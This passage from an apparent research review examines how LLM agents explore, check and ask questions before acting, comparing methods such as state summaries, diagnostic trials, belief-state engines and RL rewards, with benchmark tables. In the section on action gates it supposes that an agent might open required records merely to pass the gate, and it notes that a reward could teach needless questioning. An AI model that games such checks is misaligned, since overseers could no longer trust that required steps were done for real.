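Changing the prompt doesn't always change behaviour. In *EconEvals* (2025), agents make repeated economic decisions, such as what to purchase, over 100 periods. The researchers suspected that some models explored little because they misjudged how long the task would last or how it would be scored. They tried two changes to the prompt, but neither consistently increased exploration, and average scores fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance. More exploration also wasn't reliably linked to higher scores. In four of six comparisons, the correlation was modest and not statistically significant.

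In SafeActBench, a warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect either, possibly because it states a principle, whereas the grid prompt gives an action to take. AgentAbstain's strict instruction to refuse or ask also gave an action, and it did change behaviour, though it helped Gemini 3 Flash and hurt Claude Opus 4.7.

### A record of what the agent has seen

Park and colleagues got a larger improvement by keeping notes for the agent. After every move, a simple program updated a summary and added it to the prompt. The summary listed the cells the agent had visited, the known cells it had not visited, the obstacles, the tasks it had found and their prerequisites, and the tasks that were ready to complete. All of this followed from observations the agent had already received. Each model played 27 episodes with the summary and 27 without it:

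| Model | Summary | Success | Exploration error | Exploitation error | Steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | No | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 | 68.0 |

For GPT-4.1, this is a rise from 17 successes to 25. Both kinds of error fell and the successful episodes became shorter, so the agents were not just searching more. But the program had already listed the unvisited cells and the ready tasks for them, so they only had to pick a destination and walk there. The error measure uses the same two lists to define where a sensible agent could go next. This suggests that many of the original errors came from losing track of earlier observations, not from a preference for guessing.

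Newer models benefit less consistently. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), an agent moves around a canvas to uncover a handwritten digit. On the easier level, Gemini 3.6 Flash revisited places in 6.1% of its moves when it had a grid map of what it had seen, and in 16.3% when it had written notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 71.7% of the canvas with the map and only its current view, and 57.7% with a full history of its views. But it made more moves with the map (6.2 rather than 3.5), so some of the gain came from searching for longer. Claude Fable 5, which searched thoroughly anyway, covered slightly less of the digit with the map (76.8%) than with written notes (80.5%).

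Harris and Slivkins found that summaries and tools substantially improved models' choices on tasks of medium difficulty, but the models still fell well short of simple linear regression.

Deciding what belongs on the list is the hard part in ordinary work. A grid has a definite set of unvisited cells, but a billing system has thousands of unopened records, most of them irrelevant to any one refund. A useful summary for the billing agent would list the facts the agent still needs about C2, which someone would have to specify in advance.

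### Experiments before each plan

An agent can also be wrong about what its own actions do. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, give the example of a robot arm whose controller is off by a constant amount. An agent that assumes the controller is accurate will keep missing the target. Their method, InfoSeeker, has the model work in cycles:

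1. It plans diagnostic trials, such as moving the arm to several positions and measuring where it ends up, and carries them out.
2. It summarises what the trials revealed.
3. It uses the summary to plan and carry out actions towards the goal.
4. If the task isn't finished, it starts again.

The trials count towards a limit of 100 steps, so the agent has fewer steps left for the task itself. Fang and Ke compared InfoSeeker with four other ways of running the same models. In these tasks, they had altered the environment or hidden part of it:

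| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash: InfoSeeker | Best alternative | GPT-4o: InfoSeeker | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, faulty controller | 80% | 6% | 22% | 12% |
| Mobile robot, reversed controls | 46% | 18% | 44% | 8% |
| Paint mixing, dirty container | 80% | 60% | 78% | 76% |
| Paint mixing, wrong labels | 14% | 6% | 36% | 10% |
| One stack of blocks, unknown inventory | 62% | 22% | 34% | 20% |
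| Several stacks, unknown inventory | 34% | 36% | 26% | 50% |

The 74-point gain reported in the abstract is the result for the robot arm with Gemini, by far the largest in the table. With several stacks of blocks, InfoSeeker did no better than the best alternative, and with GPT-4o it did much worse.

Even when given the same description of the uncertainty as InfoSeeker, the best of the other methods reached only 28% on the single-stack task, compared with 62% for InfoSeeker. In a separate experiment on that task, an ordinary planner reached 42% after 310 steps, and adding the trials raised this to 82%. With both trials and summaries, the agent reached 72% in 135 steps, about half as many as it needed with trials alone.

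InfoSeeker makes agents check more often because every cycle begins with trials, whether or not anything seems wrong. The model uses some judgment in choosing which trials to run. When Fang and Ke left the environments unaltered, InfoSeeker scored between 10 points below and 12 points above the best alternative. On TravelPlanner, an existing trip-planning test, it passed 6.1% of tasks, compared with 5.6% for the best alternatives. The large gains therefore seem limited to environments that don't work as the agent expects. Both models tested are also old. Trials have to be harmless, so an agent couldn't issue a refund as an experiment.

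### Supplying the probabilities

InfoSeeker leaves the model to work out what its trials imply. Chattopadhayay and Halder instead use a separate program, the Belief-State Engine, which updates a set of probabilities, called the belief state, after every observation. The language model receives these probabilities, but not the history behind them, and chooses the next action.

They tested this with GPT-4o on the tiger problem, where each listen is right 85% of the time. In their version, the agent starts with one reading. Opening a door on that evidence has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A matching second reading raises the agent's confidence to 97% and the expected payoff to about 6.7, so listening again is worthwhile.

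GPT-4o opened a door immediately in all 40 episodes, both when it saw only the reading and when it kept a description of its beliefs in words. It succeeded 32 times in each case. With the engine, it listened 1.45 more times on average and succeeded 38 times. Waiting for a lead of two readings would take an average of about 1.7 extra listens instead of 1.45, so the agent was checking close to the right amount.

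The evidence is thin, though. In a second batch of 25 episodes, the same setup succeeded only 84% of the time, compared with 80% for the versions without the engine. The engine gave no clear advantage in reward on a larger task, in which the agent attacks a simulated network of six machines. The abstract describes six comparison methods, ten variations and a replication on an open model, but Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only two of the methods and three of the variations, and did not run the replication. The engine also needs the true probabilities of the environment, such as the 85%, which nobody can supply for most office work.

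Ding and colleagues' method, Calibrate-Then-Act, first estimates how likely the agent is to be right without checking, then puts that estimate in the prompt along with the penalty for checking. The model still has to decide what to do.

On factual questions with an optional document search, they start by asking the model how confident it is. Qwen3-8B's raw answers were almost useless, with an average gap of 62 percentage points between its stated confidence and its accuracy. Since it could answer only 23% of the questions without searching, most of the gap must have been overconfidence. A correction fitted to other questions reduced the gap to 3 points. The agent should then search if

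chance of being right after searching × discount for searching ≥ chance of being right now

If a search halves the reward and the model is right 58% of the time after searching, it should search only if its chance of being right without searching is below 29%.

In the file-reading task, the agent must write code to load a data file without knowing its format. It can test one feature of the format at a time or just try the code. A small program trained on 1,400 examples predicted each feature from the file's name with an average accuracy of 67%. This was about the best possible, because the formats were partly random.

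| Task and method | Checks | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ordinary prompt | Searched in 61.4% of cases | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Questions, with estimates | Searched in 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |
| Files, reinforcement learning | 2.13 tests per task | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Files, reinforcement learning with estimates | 1.98 tests per task | 99.1% | 0.268 |

The small improvements in reward come from better judgment about when to check rather than more checking. On the questions, the agent searched slightly more often overall, mainly where searching reduced the reward less. On the files, it ran fewer tests and, depending on the penalties, sometimes tried the code first instead of always starting with a test.

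This approach needs realistic estimates and a stated penalty for checking. A company could estimate how often its agent picks the wrong charge, but it would have to collect past cases and update the estimate when its systems changed. The file-name program would not help with files from a company that used different naming conventions.

### A gate before the action

Another option is to take the decision away from the agent. Before letting a refund call through, the harness could search the trajectory for the required reads and reject the call if any were missing. The guards that Rabinovich and colleagues used to find near misses could do this.

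A reliable gate would prevent the early actions it covered, but the agent might still fail the task. If Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had responded to every rejection by finishing its investigation and acting correctly, its success rate on SafeActBench's single-action cases would have risen from about 60% to about 98%. But it might have given up, or opened the missing records just to pass the gate. The gate would also reject reasonable guesses if the designer's list of required records was too strict.

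### Rewarding useful questions

Trinh and colleagues tried to train the judgment itself. They used reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a reward more likely, on Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They trained one version on database tasks and another on software tasks, using 120 HiL-Bench tasks for training and 30 for testing in each case. The reward has two parts:

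- **Each question** earns +0.3 if it targets an unresolved blocker and −0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats a question about a resolved one.
- **The end of the episode** earns the share of the task's blockers that the agent asked about.

In a task with four blockers, a question that hits a new one is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and a miss subtracts 0.1. Asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit is above about 15%, so the reward could in principle teach an agent to ask too many questions. An agent that resolved all four blockers but asked 20 irrelevant questions would still get 4 × 0.55 − 20 × 0.1 = 0.2, more than the zero for asking nothing, even though its Ask-F1 would be only 29%.

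Trinh and colleagues report that both precision and recall rose on the test tasks in both domains, so the trained models seem to have asked better questions, not just more of them. They also solved more tasks, although training did not reward them for it. However, each domain had only 30 test tasks, so each task accounts for more than 3 percentage points.

Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve. The transfer suggests that it learned more than a list of typical database problems. But both domains use the same ask_human tool, the same program to accept or reject questions, and the same rules for writing blockers, and every task has at least three blockers. A model could do better in both by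 learning to expect several gaps and to ask narrowly worded questions.

Every training task had something to ask about, so the model was never rewarded for recognising that its instructions were complete. Trinh and colleagues don't report a test on complete tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how the trained model would behave in ordinary work. LHAW's benign variants would be a good way to test whether it asks needless questions.

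### Training on tasks can narrow exploration

Most training rewards agents for finishing tasks, which can make them explore less. Ye and colleagues told agents to explore without a goal, before and after reinforcement learning on tasks. Average coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Part of the fall may be due to the unusual instruction rather than a loss of curiosity. In one published episode, a task-trained model looked at the room once and reported that it was done, apparently because it had been given no task. The same training had raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on tasks from 23.4% to 73.9%.

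Ye and colleagues' remedy was to mix two kinds of practice. For every five attempts at a task, the model made one attempt at free exploration, with its coverage as the reward. They then tested each version of Qwen3-4B on tasks in two ways, either starting immediately or first exploring and writing notes:

| Training | Success, starting immediately | Success, exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
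| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Mixed, five to one | 77.2% | 79.5% |

The mixed version was 3.3 points better than the task-only version even without a separate chance to explore. In failed episodes, the mixed version repeated actions less (24.9% against 63.4%) and recovered from errors more often (20.1% against 0%). Information-seeking actions rose too, but only from 1.0% to 7.5%. The main change seems to be how the agent responded when something didn't work. These behaviour figures cover only failures, though, and the two versions may have failed on different tasks.

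Exploring first raised the mixed version's success rate by another 2.3 points. That rate doesn't account for the many extra steps exploring takes, so it might not be worthwhile where each step is slow or expensive. The balance of training also matters. In the household world, a version that practised exploration ten times for every task succeeded 64.3% of the time after exploring first, compared with 92.7% for the five-to-one mixture.

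Coverage counts everything an agent discovers, useful or not. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) proposes a narrower measure, the share of an agent's visited states that lie on at least one successful path. If two agents visit 40 and 20 states, and ten of each agent's states lie on successful paths, they score 25% and 50%. The more selective agent scores higher, but an agent's score also rises when it gets better at finishing tasks, because more of the states it visits lie on a successful path.

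The gains Ye and colleagues report are better evidence about ordinary tasks than HiL-Bench's, because they come from tasks without planted gaps. The mixed version's performance also fell the least in the altered ALFWorld households, as long as it explored first. But those households had the same kinds of room, object and command as the ones it had trained in. A company's billing system would be much less familiar, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that many real environments are too large to explore fully before starting work.
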